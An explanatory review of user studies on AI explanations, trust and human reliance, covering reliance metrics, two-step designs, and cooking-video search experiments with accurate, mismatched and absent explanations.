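# AI explanations and calibrated trust in video search and text tasks

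## Measuring trust and reliance in user studies

An AI explanation is information that a system shows with an answer to indicate why it gave that answer. A video search tool may point to the seconds of footage where it found an action. A tool that sorts reviews may highlight the words that counted towards "positive", and a chatbot can write out its reasons in sentences. Designers add explanations for several purposes, but most experiments test whether they help people accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones, which researchers call appropriate reliance.

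Several of the best-known experiments on video search and on text tasks date from 2019 to 2021, when AI systems were far weaker than today's. Their results conflict with each other and with later work. Some of these conflicts reflect real differences, but others arise only because studies calculate their rates over different sets of cases, which can make the same person look too trusting or too wary.

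### Explanations and the black-box comparison

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026), a doctoral thesis from Copenhagen, distinguishes three common forms of explanation for text. Highlights mark the parts of the input that most affected the model's output. One way to find them is to delete or mask each word in turn, rerun the model and score the word by how much the output changes. The interface then colours the words with the highest scores. Natural language explanations are free text and need not reuse the wording of the input. Chain-of-thought explanations are the step-by-step reasoning that a language model writes before its answer.

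An explanation can do well on one of three criteria, veracity, plausibility and utility, and badly on another. Veracity is how truthfully the explanation reflects what the model used to reach its answer (Sun calls this faithfulness). Plausibility is whether it makes sense to a reader, and utility is whether it helps the reader with a task, such as making more accurate decisions. A fluent, persuasive explanation may have little to do with the computation behind the answer, and readers cannot easily tell when this is the case.

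User studies mostly test utility, usually by comparing an AI that explains its answers with a black-box version, in which the same AI gives the same answers on the same cases without explanations. If experimenters assign people to the two versions at random, a difference in behaviour comes from the explanations and not from a better AI or keener participants. The comparison does not show why the explanations had their effect. They may have exposed a mistake, taught the reader something about the case, or only made the system look competent.

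### A belief and a behaviour

Trust is a person's belief that the AI will perform well. Reliance is using the AI's answer as one's own. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference with a bank client, who may distrust an adviser but still decide that following the advice is the best option, or trust the adviser in general but reject one recommendation. Confidence in one's own judgement and the risk of the decision also affect reliance, whatever the level of trust.

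Trust and reliance therefore need different measures. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Schemmer and colleagues asked people how far they agreed, on a seven-point scale, with statements such as "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy." *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures, describes a standard 12-item scale, Trust in Automation, and a three-item short form. Scores on both changed when researchers varied how trustworthy the system was, and the short form predicted people's intention to rely on it. But people may not act on their intentions, and a high score cannot show that the trust was deserved. Records of behaviour have the opposite limitation. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that chatbot logs preserve what users typed next but reveal little about their private beliefs.

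Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the AI is, both overall and from case to case. To tell whether a person's trust is becoming calibrated, researchers need to know their prior trust, which is the trust they already have when a task begins. Human-factors researchers divide trust into a dispositional part (a general readiness to trust machines), a situational part (the setting and the stakes) and a learned part (experience with similar systems). Prior trust can draw on both general disposition and earlier experience.

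*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) separates prior trust from learning more carefully than most studies. In varying order, 240 participants did three tasks with a scripted AI that was right 30% of the time when spotting grammatical errors, 60% when planning a trip and 90% when answering questions about images. Before each task, participants rated from 0 to 100 the chance that the AI would get the next item right. They rated it again after each of ten trials, having seen the correct answer. The AI gave no explanations, and participants decided whether to delegate each item before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment examines trust and delegation in their simplest form.

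Participants' opening estimates, made before they saw any evidence, were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. Experience with one task also carried over to the next, although the tasks had little in common. People who finished one task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next about 3 points higher.

Within a task, people learned slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared each change of estimate with the change that Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, would prescribe:

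ideal change = (outcome − current estimate) ÷ (strength of the first estimate + number of outcomes seen)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The strength of the first estimate is the number of earlier trials the person treats it as being worth. Somebody who starts at 60%, with a strength of 9, and then sees one right answer should move up by 0.4 ÷ 10, or 4 percentage points, to 64%. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, so this person would end up near 62%.

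Prior trust matters in experiments on explanations, which often last only ten or twenty cases. Random assignment spreads trusting and sceptical people evenly over the two versions, so prior trust should not bias the comparison of averages. But a study that measures trust only at the end cannot show whether explanations worked differently for initially trusting people than for initially sceptical ones.

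### Two ways to be wrong

The simplest measure of reliance is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. It takes no account of whether the AI was right. Two further rates do:

over-reliance rate = wrong AI answers accepted ÷ all wrong AI answers

under-reliance rate = right AI answers rejected ÷ all right AI answers

Suppose the task has 100 yes-or-no questions and the AI answers 80 of them correctly. User A accepts all 80 right answers and rejects all 20 wrong ones. User B accepts 64 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong yes-or-no answer gives the right one, so B, who rejects 4 wrong answers, gets 64 + 4 = 68 questions right. The last column shows a user who accepts every answer.

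| | User A | User B | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted (of 80) | 80 | 64 | 80 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted (of 20) | 0 | 16 | 20 |
| Agreement rate | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| Over-reliance rate | 0% | 80% | 100% |
| Under-reliance rate | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Final accuracy | 100% | 68% | 80% |

A and B have the same agreement rate, but their accuracy differs by 32 points. B accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, like someone who ignored the questions and rejected every fifth answer, and would have been more accurate accepting every answer. B's agreement rate still looks well calibrated because, at 80%, it equals the AI's accuracy.

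Accuracy alone can also mislead. If explanations raise people's acceptance of right and wrong answers by the same number of points, accuracy rises whenever the AI is right more than half the time. With the 80%-accurate AI above, a ten-point rise in acceptance gains 8 correct answers per 100 and loses 2, so accuracy goes up by six points even though people are no better at spotting mistakes.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested an AI that draws on several kinds of input and gives either one fused recommendation or a separate one for each kind. Participants saw the advice with or without written explanations. Explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with fused advice and by 3.8 with separate advice, but the paper warns against reading this gain as a sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. When the AI was wrong, participants corrected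 it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. The effect of explanations on following the advice also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice.

### Asking for the person's own answer first

All the measures so far work in a one-step design, where participants see the AI's answer from the start. None of them lets the experimenter tell whether a participant who accepts a correct answer was persuaded by the AI or would have given that answer anyway.

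In a two-step design, the person answers alone, sees the AI's answer, and then gives a final answer. Researchers took this format from older work on human advice, which calls the person who decides the "judge" and the one who recommends the "advisor". Comparing the first and final answers shows whether the person changed their mind after seeing the AI's answer, which makes several new measures possible.

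The switch rate, which He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, call the switch fraction, covers only cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed:

switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases of initial disagreement

Like the agreement rate, it treats good and bad switches alike. Schemmer and colleagues split it by who was right:

relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong first answer to the AI's right one ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

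relative self-reliance = right first answers kept against wrong AI advice ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

Both measures run from 0 to 1, and 1 is ideal. Schemmer and colleagues report them as a pair because a single number would not show whether a person relies on the AI too much or too little. The measures exclude cases where the person and the AI agreed from the start, since it is impossible to tell whether the person was relying on the AI or on their own judgment.

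User C, who answers the same 100 questions first alone and then with the AI's answer, shows the difference this makes. Alone, C gets 70 right. C and the AI are both right on 58 questions and both wrong on 8. They disagree on the other 34, where the AI is right in 22 and C in 12. C keeps the first answer whenever the AI agrees with it, and switches to the AI's answer in 11 of the 22 cases where the AI is right and 3 of the 12 where C is right. The switch rate is therefore 14 out of 34, or 41%. Relative AI reliance is 11 out of 22, or 50%, and relative self-reliance is 9 out of 12, or 75%. C finishes with 78 correct answers and, again, an agreement rate of 80%.

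Whether C relies too much or too little depends on the denominator, and published work does not agree on one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance and under-reliance with all initial disagreements as the denominator. The table applies three conventions to C.

| What goes in the denominator | C's over-reliance | C's under-reliance |
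|---|---|---|
| Every case where the AI was wrong (over) or right (under) | 11 of 20 = 55% | 11 of 80 = 14% |
| Only cases where C's first answer was right and the AI wrong (over), or the reverse (under) | 3 of 12 = 25% | 11 of 22 = 50% |
| All initial disagreements (Raees and Papangelis) | 3 of 34 = 9% | 11 of 34 = 32% |

The top row suggests that C relies too much on the AI and accepts its mistakes, while the other two rows suggest that C relies on it too little. The gap comes mostly from the 8 questions that C and the AI both got wrong, which the top row counts as over-reliance even though the AI did not change C's answers. Both conventions are valid. The top row measures how many AI errors survive a human check, which is useful in practice. The middle row measures the AI's influence on the person, and its two values equal 1 minus relative self-reliance and 1 minus relative AI reliance.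 However, percentages from studies with different denominators cannot be compared directly, even when both are labeled "over-reliance".

When the answer is a number, such as a sales forecast, people can move part of the way. Weight of advice records how far:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (AI's answer − first answer)

A person who first says 100, sees the AI's 140 and settles on 116 has a weight of advice of 16 ÷ 40 = 0.4. Zero means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. (The appendix to Raees and Papangelis prints the fraction upside down.) The ratio is unstable when the two starting numbers are close, because a small revision divided by a tiny gap can give almost any value. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), a forecasting experiment, therefore drops cases with a gap under five units, then sets ratios below 0 to 0 and ratios above 1 to 1. As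 a result, someone who moves away from the advice gets the same score as someone who ignores it. The average weight was 0.41 for advice from a personal AI and 0.44 for advice from a human expert. Whether a weight of 0.41 is appropriate depends on whether the advice was good. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) makes the general point that switch rates and weights of advice describe how people rely on AI, while judging whether they rely on it appropriately takes separate measurements for good and bad outputs.

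### What researchers actually count

Raees and Papangelis looked for experiments that measured appropriate reliance by behaviour and not only by questionnaire. They kept 22 studies, published between 2020 and 2025, from 729 search results and found three approaches among them. Ten studies compare the final answer with the AI's correctness, which gives simple over- and under-reliance rates. Another ten use Schemmer and colleagues' approach, which considers whether the person kept or changed their first answer. The remaining two use a scheme for classifying whether the technology dominated the person, for better or worse. It labels all eight combinations of right and wrong across the first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, including those in which the person and the AI agreed.

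Accuracy was the most common measure, used in 16 of the studies. Thirteen measured over-reliance and only eight measured under-reliance. Raees and Papangelis see this as an imbalance, and it could bias conclusions about whether explanations help. If a study counts only the wrong answers people accept, it can't show that an explanation helped them accept correct answers they would otherwise have rejected. The reviewed studies are also among the more careful in the field, because the review excluded papers that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching.

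Two other features of these 22 studies limit how well their results generalize. Twenty recruited lay people or crowd workers, often for tasks outside their experience, and nearly all used questions with a fixed set of answers, one of them correct. A chatbot's reply of several paragraphs can be partly right, and a user may keep one sentence and discard the rest. Raees and Papangelis found little work on how to measure this partial reliance.

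Twenty of the 22 also used a design with two or more steps. This is understandable, because relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance cannot be calculated without a first answer. But the design assumes that asking for a first answer does not much change later behaviour.

### Whether answering first changes reliance

There was reason to doubt that assumption. Some researchers have recommended the two-step design to reduce over-reliance, because people who have committed to their own answer should be harder to sway. In an experiment published in 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that the two-step design reduced over-reliance more than showing an explanation in a one-step design did.

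*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs, each with and without explanations. Participants played staff in a university support office. They read the grades, family background and fee payments of 15 second-year students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. The AI was a simulation with prepared answers. It was wrong on 4 of the 15 students, for an accuracy of 73%, close to the 70% people reached unaided in a pilot. The explanation listed the three facts about the student that best fitted the AI's prediction. After the last case, participants filled in a trust questionnaire. The analysis covered 298 people, 152 of them in the one-step design.

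Spillner and colleagues found that answering first increased over-reliance. People in the two-step design were more likely to accept the AI's wrong answers (a coefficient of 0.46 on the log-odds scale, p = .001), with or without explanations. Explanations themselves had no significant effect on over-reliance. The researchers suggest that people who had already thought about a case were more open to the AI's answer. This is possible, but the experiment did not test it.

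Everyone saw the same four wrong answers, so the result could partly reflect those particular students. Participants had nothing at stake and never learned during the task whether they had been right. The result is probably too weak to show that answering first generally makes over-reliance worse, but it does show that answering first does not dependably protect against over-reliance and that the two-step design is not a neutral way to measure it. Comparing explained and black-box versions within one design is still fair, but comparing over-reliance rates between two-step and one-step studies is much riskier.

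The difference in trust between people who see explanations and people who don't may also vary with the study design. In the two-step design, people who saw explanations reported higher average trust than those who saw none (3.34 versus 3.20 out of 5). In the one-step design, they reported lower average trust (3.09 versus 3.25). This interaction between explanations and design was statistically significant.

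Reported trust and reliance were also only weakly correlated. A person's trust score had a correlation of .25 with both their agreement rate and their switch rate, so trust accounts for about 6% (.25 squared) of the variation between people in either measure. Spillner and colleagues conclude that questionnaires and behaviour capture distinct things.

Some of the weakness in that correlation is probably noise. If every participant had had the same 73% chance of agreeing with the AI on each case, luck alone would have produced a standard deviation of about .11 in their agreement rates over 15 cases. The observed standard deviation was .125, which leaves so little stable difference between people that no questionnaire could have predicted agreement very well. Group averages are less affected by this noise, and they also suggest that trust and reliance are only weakly related. Participants who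 thought they knew little about the subject reported less trust in the AI, but their reliance on it did not measurably differ. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, explanations changed what people did but barely changed average trust, which was 4.40 on the seven-point scale with explanations and 4.45 without them.

### The baselines a study needs

A result for people working with an AI that explains its answers means little unless it is compared with at least three others: people alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI without explanations.

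Leaving out the black-box version, in which the AI gives answers without explanations, is the most serious omission. Suppose people score 60% unaided and 75% with an AI that explains its answers. The explanations may account for all of the 15-point gain or none of it, because the answers alone might have produced the same rise. The person-alone baseline shows whether the assistance helped at all. A two-step design gets this baseline from the answers people give before they see the AI's, whereas a one-step design needs a separate group that never sees the AI.

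AI-alone accuracy sets the harder test. Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either alone:

accuracy together > the higher of (person alone, AI alone)

In Spillner and colleagues' experiment, 67% of first answers in the two-step groups were correct, compared with 73% of final answers overall. The final answers were six points more accurate than those of people alone, but no more accurate than the AI alone, which also scored 73%. Schemmer and colleagues define appropriate reliance as the person and the AI together outperforming either one alone. This is stricter than the case-by-case definition, which is accepting the AI's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. People can get much better at that without the pair outperforming both the person and the AI.

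Their own experiment had all three baselines. Two hundred people judged in two steps whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with an AI that either gave only its verdict or also highlighted the words behind it. With highlights, people changed their minds more often when they should have. Relative AI reliance rose from 30% to 39%, which was borderline significant (p = .05). Relative self-reliance went from 72% to 69%, no clear sign that people were misled more often. After seeing the AI's answers, the verdict-only group's accuracy fell from 55.5% to 53.9%, while the highlights group's rose from 53.9% to 56.3%. These changes differed significantly, but the groups' final accuracy did not. People working with the AI did not perform significantly better than people alone, so the experiment did not meet the complementary test.

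The experimenters set the AI-alone accuracy in that study by choosing which reviews to include. The classifier was 86% accurate on hotel reviews in general, but they chose 16 reviews of which it got exactly half wrong. Each participant therefore saw eight wrong answers, twice as many as in Spillner and colleagues' study. Accepting every answer would have scored only 50% on this sample, compared with about 86% on ordinary reviews. Including so many errors makes it easier to measure how people handle them, but the results are a poor guide to accuracy in use.

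Time needs its own baseline because efficiency, the time or effort spent per task, can worsen while accuracy improves. Reading explanations and giving first answers both take time. In Spillner and colleagues' study, participants took 16.4 minutes on average to finish in the two-step design and 13.8 in the one-step design. Most experiments report time and accuracy separately, though a few combine them into an information transfer rate. A decision-theoretic measure instead compares people with an ideal user of the same information.

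## Checking cooking videos with accurate and mismatched explanations

Somebody who wants to know whether a cook cut an orange may have to watch the whole recording, and an AI that points to the right few seconds could save most of that effort. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity*, tested such an AI on kitchen videos, comparing it with a black-box version and with people working alone. They also gave one group explanations from other queries, to test the effect of explanations unrelated to the AI's answers.

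### How the system answers a query

The videos come from TACoS, a public collection of kitchen recordings in which annotators labelled every frame by hand. Most last about two minutes. The system recognizes 28 labels: 12 actions, 7 objects, 8 locations and one label for "nothing". It represents an activity as an action, an object and a location, so the question "Did the person cut the orange on the plate?" becomes (cut, orange, plate).

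GoogLeNet, a 2014 neural network for classifying images that the researchers retrained on kitchen footage, first assigns labels to each frame separately. It is far weaker than current video models. Because it doesn't use information from earlier frames, it can detect a carrot in one frame, miss it in the next and detect it again in the one after.

A probabilistic layer then corrects these labels. It treats them as readings from an unreliable sensor and estimates the true labels from two kinds of regularity: some labels tend to occur together, and activities rarely change from one frame to the next. Roy, Nourani and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos*, write the model as

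P(y₁ … yₙ | x₁ … xₙ) = P(y₁ | x₁) × P(y₂ | x₂, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | xₙ, yₙ₋₁)

where x stands for the network's labels for a frame and y for the true ones. After the first frame, each frame's true labels depend only on the network's output for that frame and on the true labels of the frame before. If the carrot disappears for a single frame, the model can therefore put it back. In tests by Roy, Nourani and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable Activity Recognition in Videos using Deep Learning and Tractable Probabilistic Models*, the extra layer cut the share of wrong labels from 13.9% to 11.6%.

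The system then joins neighbouring frames with the same most likely activity into a segment. To answer a query, it looks for segments that match the query's action, object and location. If it finds any, it answers yes and shows them; otherwise, it answers no and shows near misses. For a query about taking a knife out of a drawer, the near misses might be segments where the cook takes a peeler out of the drawer or a knife out of the cupboard.

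The viewer sees three kinds of explanation:

- Coloured bars under the video's progress bar mark the relevant segments. The system selects the first one automatically, and clicking on a bar takes the viewer to the start of that segment.
- Component scores, from 0 to 1, show how probable the model thinks each action, object and location is in the selected segment.
- A short list gives the three likeliest combinations of action, object and location.

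All three come from the probabilistic layer, which also produces the answer, so their veracity is high for that layer. They do not show why the neural network labeled a patch of pixels as an orange.

### Four groups and twenty queries

Nourani and colleagues recruited 160 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and put 40 in each of four groups. The no-AI group had only the video player. The black-box group also saw the AI's answer. The accurate-explanation group saw the answer with the system's explanations for it, and the mismatched group saw the same answer with the system's explanations for a different query. The researchers checked beforehand that none of the mismatched explanations happened to point to relevant footage.

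Each participant answered 20 yes-or-no queries, five about each of four videos, with no time limit. The AI's normal accuracy was above 92%, which would have left participants hardly any mistakes to catch, so the researchers chose queries that lowered it to 80% (16 of 20). The screen showed the correct answer after every response, so participants could see how often the AI was right, unlike those in Spillner and colleagues' experiment.

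In a second task, the three groups with an AI saw 20 new queries about new videos, without answers or explanations, and predicted the AI's answers. They also estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Participants who had learned how the system worked should have been able to tell which queries it would get wrong.

### Speed, errors and agreement

After quality checks, 156 people remained in the analysis. The table compares each group with the black-box group and counts only statistically significant differences.

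| Group | Time per query | Errors | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No clear difference | No clear difference | Not applicable |
| Accurate explanations | Faster | Fewer | Higher |
| Mismatched explanations | Faster | More | Lower |

People who saw only the AI's answers did not do significantly better than people with no AI. A bare "yes" doesn't show where to look, so a careful person still has to search the video. People with accurate explanations were faster and made fewer errors than both groups.

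Roy and colleagues report average times of 986 seconds for the black-box group and 517 seconds for the accurate-explanation group. They label these times "per trial", which can't be right, because whole sessions lasted between 25 and 55 minutes and the accompanying plot stops at 80 seconds. An earlier draft, Roy (2019), labels the same numbers simply as seconds. They are almost certainly totals for all 20 queries, which makes about 49 seconds per query with the black-box version and 26 with explanations. The accurate-explanation group was faster even though the explanation groups also had to rate how helpful each explanation was.

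Accuracy rose from 86.9% to 90.3%, or from about 2.6 errors in 20 queries to 1.9. Because the accurate-explanation group did better than people alone and better than the AI's 80%, it achieved complementary performance, which Schemmer and colleagues' hotel-review experiment did not. But the choice of queries made this easier. People in this group accepted 93% of the AI's right answers and rejected 78% of its wrong ones. If they had done the same with an AI that was right 92% of the time, their accuracy would have been

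0.92 × 0.93 + 0.08 × 0.78 = 0.92

which is no better than accepting every answer. People might behave differently with a more accurate AI, so this is only a rough guide. The time saving would probably survive, since it does not depend on the AI making many mistakes.

### Whether people caught the AI's errors

Participants agreed with the AI 74.4% of the time in the black-box group and 79.0% of the time in the accurate-explanation group, close to the AI's accuracy of 80%. Nourani and colleagues interpreted the high agreement and low error rate as a sign that accurate explanations helped people notice when the AI was wrong. Agreement alone cannot show this, because it includes cases where people accepted the AI's mistakes.

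Agreement and accuracy together can settle the matter when every query has a yes-or-no answer. For 16 right and 4 wrong AI answers:

right answers accepted = 10 × (agreement + accuracy) − 2

wrong answers accepted = 10 × (agreement − accuracy) + 2

With both rates written as fractions, the black-box group accepted 14.1 of the 16 right answers and 0.75 of the 4 wrong ones. The accurate-explanation group accepted 14.9 and 0.87. Roy and colleagues' own breakdown of the answers gives the same result:

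| | Black-box version | Accurate explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy | 86.9% | 90.3% |
| Agreement rate | 74.4% | 79.0% |
| Under-reliance (right AI answers rejected) | 11.7% | 6.7% |
| Over-reliance (wrong AI answers accepted) | 18.8% | 21.7% |

Accuracy rose only because participants accepted more of the AI's right answers. They caught slightly fewer of its mistakes when they had explanations, but the difference was not statistically significant (p > .43). Roy and colleagues conclude that the explanations created no significant unwarranted trust. This describes the test result fairly, but each participant saw only four wrong answers, too few to rule out a moderate rise in over-reliance.

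The layout of the screen may help explain why people did not catch more errors. If the AI wrongly answers yes, it shows the footage where it detected the activity, and the viewer can see that the activity isn't there. If it wrongly answers no, it shows near misses, and the moment it missed may be somewhere else in the video. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that their interface drew more attention to false detections than to missed ones. The published results do not separate the four wrong answers by type, so they don't show whether explanations helped with one type of error and hurt with the other.

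The prediction task also provided no evidence that people had learned how the AI worked. The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted its answers, how often they expected it to be right, or how accurate they estimated it to be. Nourani and colleagues suspect that 20 queries with four mistakes gave people too little to learn from. The simplest explanation for the benefit is that accurate segments directed people to the evidence. A viewer who can jump to the moment when the cook cuts the orange doesn't need to know anything about the model, and a plain search tool that found the same moment might have helped just as much.

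### Mistrust or misdirection

The mismatched group's results are harder to interpret. Its members were about as fast as people with accurate explanations, but they made more errors than any other group and agreed with the AI least. They also rated their explanations as less useful.

Nourani and colleagues' main interpretation is that senseless explanations destroyed people's trust, so people quickly dismissed the AI's answers, including the right ones. They considered whether automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine suggests, could instead explain the speed and the errors, but rejected this because people with that bias would have agreed with the AI more often.

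The arithmetic supports part of their case. The mismatched group had lower agreement and lower accuracy than the black-box group, so by the first formula it must have accepted fewer right answers, which is under-reliance. It also accepted more wrong answers if its accuracy fell further than its agreement, but the published tests do not compare the two drops. The formulas also cannot show why people rejected right answers.

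Mistrust alone doesn't explain the results very well. A person who stops trusting the AI can ignore it and watch the video, and should then do about as well as somebody with no AI. Yet the mismatched group made significantly more errors than the no-AI group. Mistrust could explain this only if people also tended to answer the opposite of what the AI said, or lost interest and rushed. Nourani and colleagues suggest both. But participants had seen after every query that the AI was usually right, and the mismatched group's estimates of its accuracy were not significantly lower than those of the other groups.

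People may instead have trusted the segments and looked in the wrong place. Suppose the cook cuts an orange near the end of a video and the AI correctly answers yes, but the coloured bar marks a moment near the beginning when the cook is washing a carrot. The viewer jumps there, sees no orange and quickly answers no, which is wrong and disagrees with the AI. Many such answers would produce the pattern that Nourani and colleagues found, without any loss of trust in the AI. This would also explain why both explanation groups were faster than the black-box group, because both would have used the segments to decide where to look and when to stop, even though only one group's segments led to the right place.

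Mistrust and misdirection would lead to different errors. The table shows the extreme case of each, in which a misdirected viewer never finds the activity and a distrustful viewer always disagrees with the AI's answer.

| Did the activity happen? | AI's answer | Misdirected viewer | Distrustful viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Answers no (wrong) | Answers no (wrong) |
| No | No | Answers no (right) | Answers yes (wrong) |
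| Yes | No | Answers no (wrong) | Answers yes (right) |
| No | Yes | Answers no (right) | Answers no (right) |

If misdirection was the main cause, the extra errors should occur mostly on queries about activities that did happen. If it was mistrust, there should also be many errors on queries where the AI correctly answered no. The published analyses pool all 20 queries, so they cannot show which was the main cause, though the original data could.

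A misplaced marker can do this kind of damage in visual search. In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) asked people to find a letter T among Ls on a noisy background. For one group, a red circle marked the T on 75% of the trials that contained one and an L on the other 25%. When the circle marked an L, people found the T only 42% of the time, compared with 63% in a group that never saw circles. The circles still helped overall, raising the detection rate to 78%.

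Studies of mammograms report similar results. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, describes earlier laboratory work in which volunteers missed many more cancers when a computer marked the wrong area. Kunar attributes this to people coming to depend on the marks and no longer using their own judgement. In Kunar's new experiment, volunteers who searched each image before the marks appeared missed fewer cancers than those who saw the marks from the start. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, add that conspicuous marks capture attention, which may worsen this over-reliance.

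The comparison with the cooking videos has a weak point, however. In another group tested by Moher and colleagues, the circle marked the T only 25% of the time. A misplaced circle did no measurable harm in that group, and people found the T 62% of the time. The mismatched segments were even less useful than those circles, and the correct answer appeared after every query, so attentive participants should have learned to ignore the segments. But they had only 20 queries to learn this, compared with 300 trials and 50 practice trials in the letter search. A marker is also harder to ignore in a video, because a viewer can't take in the whole recording at a glance.

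Misdirection probably caused at least some of the errors, because it explains participants' speed and their poor results relative to the no-AI group more simply than mistrust does. But mistrust could also have contributed, and rushing may have added to both effects. If misdirection played a part, people relied too little on the AI's answers because they relied too much on its explanations. A cleaner experiment would vary the parts of the display separately. For example, wrong scores and activity lists without segment bars could still cause mistrust, but they could not send anyone to the wrong part of the video.

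### Explanations that are true and explanations that make sense

Nourani and colleagues also based the mistrust interpretation on an experiment they had published a year earlier. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019), 60 students watched what they believed was an AI sorting pictures of cats and dogs. The researchers had in fact prepared the answers, which were 95% correct for half the students and 70% correct for the rest.

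The researchers had also drawn the explanations by hand, as red boxes over parts of each picture. One third of the students saw boxes over features that people use to recognise an animal, such as eyes, ears and paws. Another third saw boxes over the background or an indistinct patch of fur, and the rest saw no boxes. Before the experiment, 14 other people had rated the boxes, and the researchers redrew or dropped any that did not clearly seem sensible or senseless.

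After reviewing 40 pictures, the students predicted whether the system would classify each of 50 new ones correctly, then estimated its accuracy as a percentage. Students who had seen senseless boxes expected significantly more failures than either of the other groups, and their accuracy estimates were significantly lower than those of students who had seen no boxes. Sensible boxes did not raise expectations above the level of the group without explanations.

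The result fits the idea that people lose confidence in a system whose reasons look absurd, even when they can see how often it is right. But the study measured expected accuracy and not reliance, because people can tell cats from dogs without an AI's help. In the cooking experiment, the researchers measured both and found no significant effect of explanations on expected accuracy. The argument that senseless explanations lower people's expectations, and that low expectations lead them to reject right answers, therefore depends on combining the two experiments.

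The image study varied meaningfulness, which Sun calls plausibility, whereas the cooking study set out to vary veracity. If a classifier has learned to recognise dogs by the grass they stand on, highlighting the grass is a truthful explanation that looks odd, while a box around the dog's ears looks sensible but is untruthful. The image study had no classifier, so its boxes were neither truthful nor untruthful. The mismatched explanations in the cooking study did not reflect how the AI had reached its answer, but they also made no sense for the query, so the experiment cannot show that low veracity does harm on its own. A false but convincing explanation might well have made people agree with the AI more.

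The distinction also affects what counts as a mistake by the user. Nourani and colleagues describe the students who saw senseless boxes as underestimating the system, because they expected it to do worse than it had so far. With a real classifier, that expectation could be sensible. A classifier that identifies dogs by the grass around them may do well on the first 40 pictures and then fail on a picture of a dog on a sofa.

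## Auditing kitchen videos after a good or a bad first impression

The first few answers a person gets from an AI may not be typical of the rest. Someone who sees its strengths first may keep trusting it on tasks it does badly, or may ignore it on tasks it does well after seeing its failures first. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) tested this with another version of the cooking-video system in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*. They expected explanations to reduce the effect of a misleading first impression and make people more accurate, but found no evidence of either.

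### Nine rules and thirty videos

A tutorial introduced participants to a restaurant owner who wanted to know whether the staff had followed the kitchen rules during the past week. The evidence was 30 videos, six for each weekday. Each video showed one cook preparing one food. One rule barred the staff from using pineapple on more than three days a week, and another allowed them to cut carrots only on rectangular boards. Participants marked each rule as followed or not.

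Participants answered these questions themselves, using the AI's detections. They chose an action, an object and a location from three menus, and the system sorted the videos into those where it detected the activity and those where it did not. Most rules took several searches to check. For the pineapple rule, a participant might search for any activity involving pineapple, note the weekdays of the matching videos and open some of them to see whether the AI was right.

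With explanations, an opened video came with the segment bars, component scores and likely combinations used in the earlier study. The black-box version showed only the video and whether the AI had found the activity in it. The thumbnails in the search results differed too. With explanations they showed the frame most relevant to the search, and without them the middle frame of the video. (An early report of the experiment, *Investigating the Importance of First Impressions and Explainable AI* (Nourani, Rahman and colleagues, 2020), describes this main screen as the same for everyone.)

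Four rules concerned things the AI recognized with an accuracy above 92% for each, and four concerned things it often missed or reported wrongly. The ninth rule, that employees wash their hands as soon as they enter the kitchen, was an attention check. It sounds plausible, but the staff did not always follow it, so a student who marked it as followed had probably not watched the videos.

Half the students got a list with the AI's strengths at the top and its weaknesses at the bottom, and half got the reverse. The attention check stayed in the middle. Nobody had to follow the list, but people in pilot tests worked through it from top to bottom, as the tutorial did.

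The researchers recruited 116 university students, who took part online for course credit, and dropped six who failed the attention check. That left 110:

| | Strengths first | Weaknesses first |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 28 | 26 |
| Black-box version | 29 | 27 |

The 2020 report lists 120 recruits, 114 of whom passed, but its test statistics are the same as the later ones and fit a sample of 110.

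### Better answers after a bad start

In the table of main results, F compares the difference between groups with the variation among people in the same group. η² (strictly, partial η²) is the share of variation that a factor accounts for after setting aside the other factor's share. A dash means no significant difference.

| Measure | Weaknesses first, compared with strengths first | Explanations, compared with the black-box version |
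|---|---|---|
| Rules answered wrongly | Fewer: F(1,106) = 6.55, η² = .058 | – |
| Time spent on the rules | – | – |
| Searches per rule | – | Fewer: F(1,106) = 4.94, η² = .045 |
| Estimated accuracy on the AI's strengths | Lower: F(1,106) = 6.24, η² = .056 | – |
| Confidence in those estimates | Lower: F(1,106) = 3.94, η² = .036 | – |
| Estimated accuracy on the AI's weaknesses | – | – |

The effect of order on errors was moderate, at about half a standard deviation, and explanations did not measurably change it.

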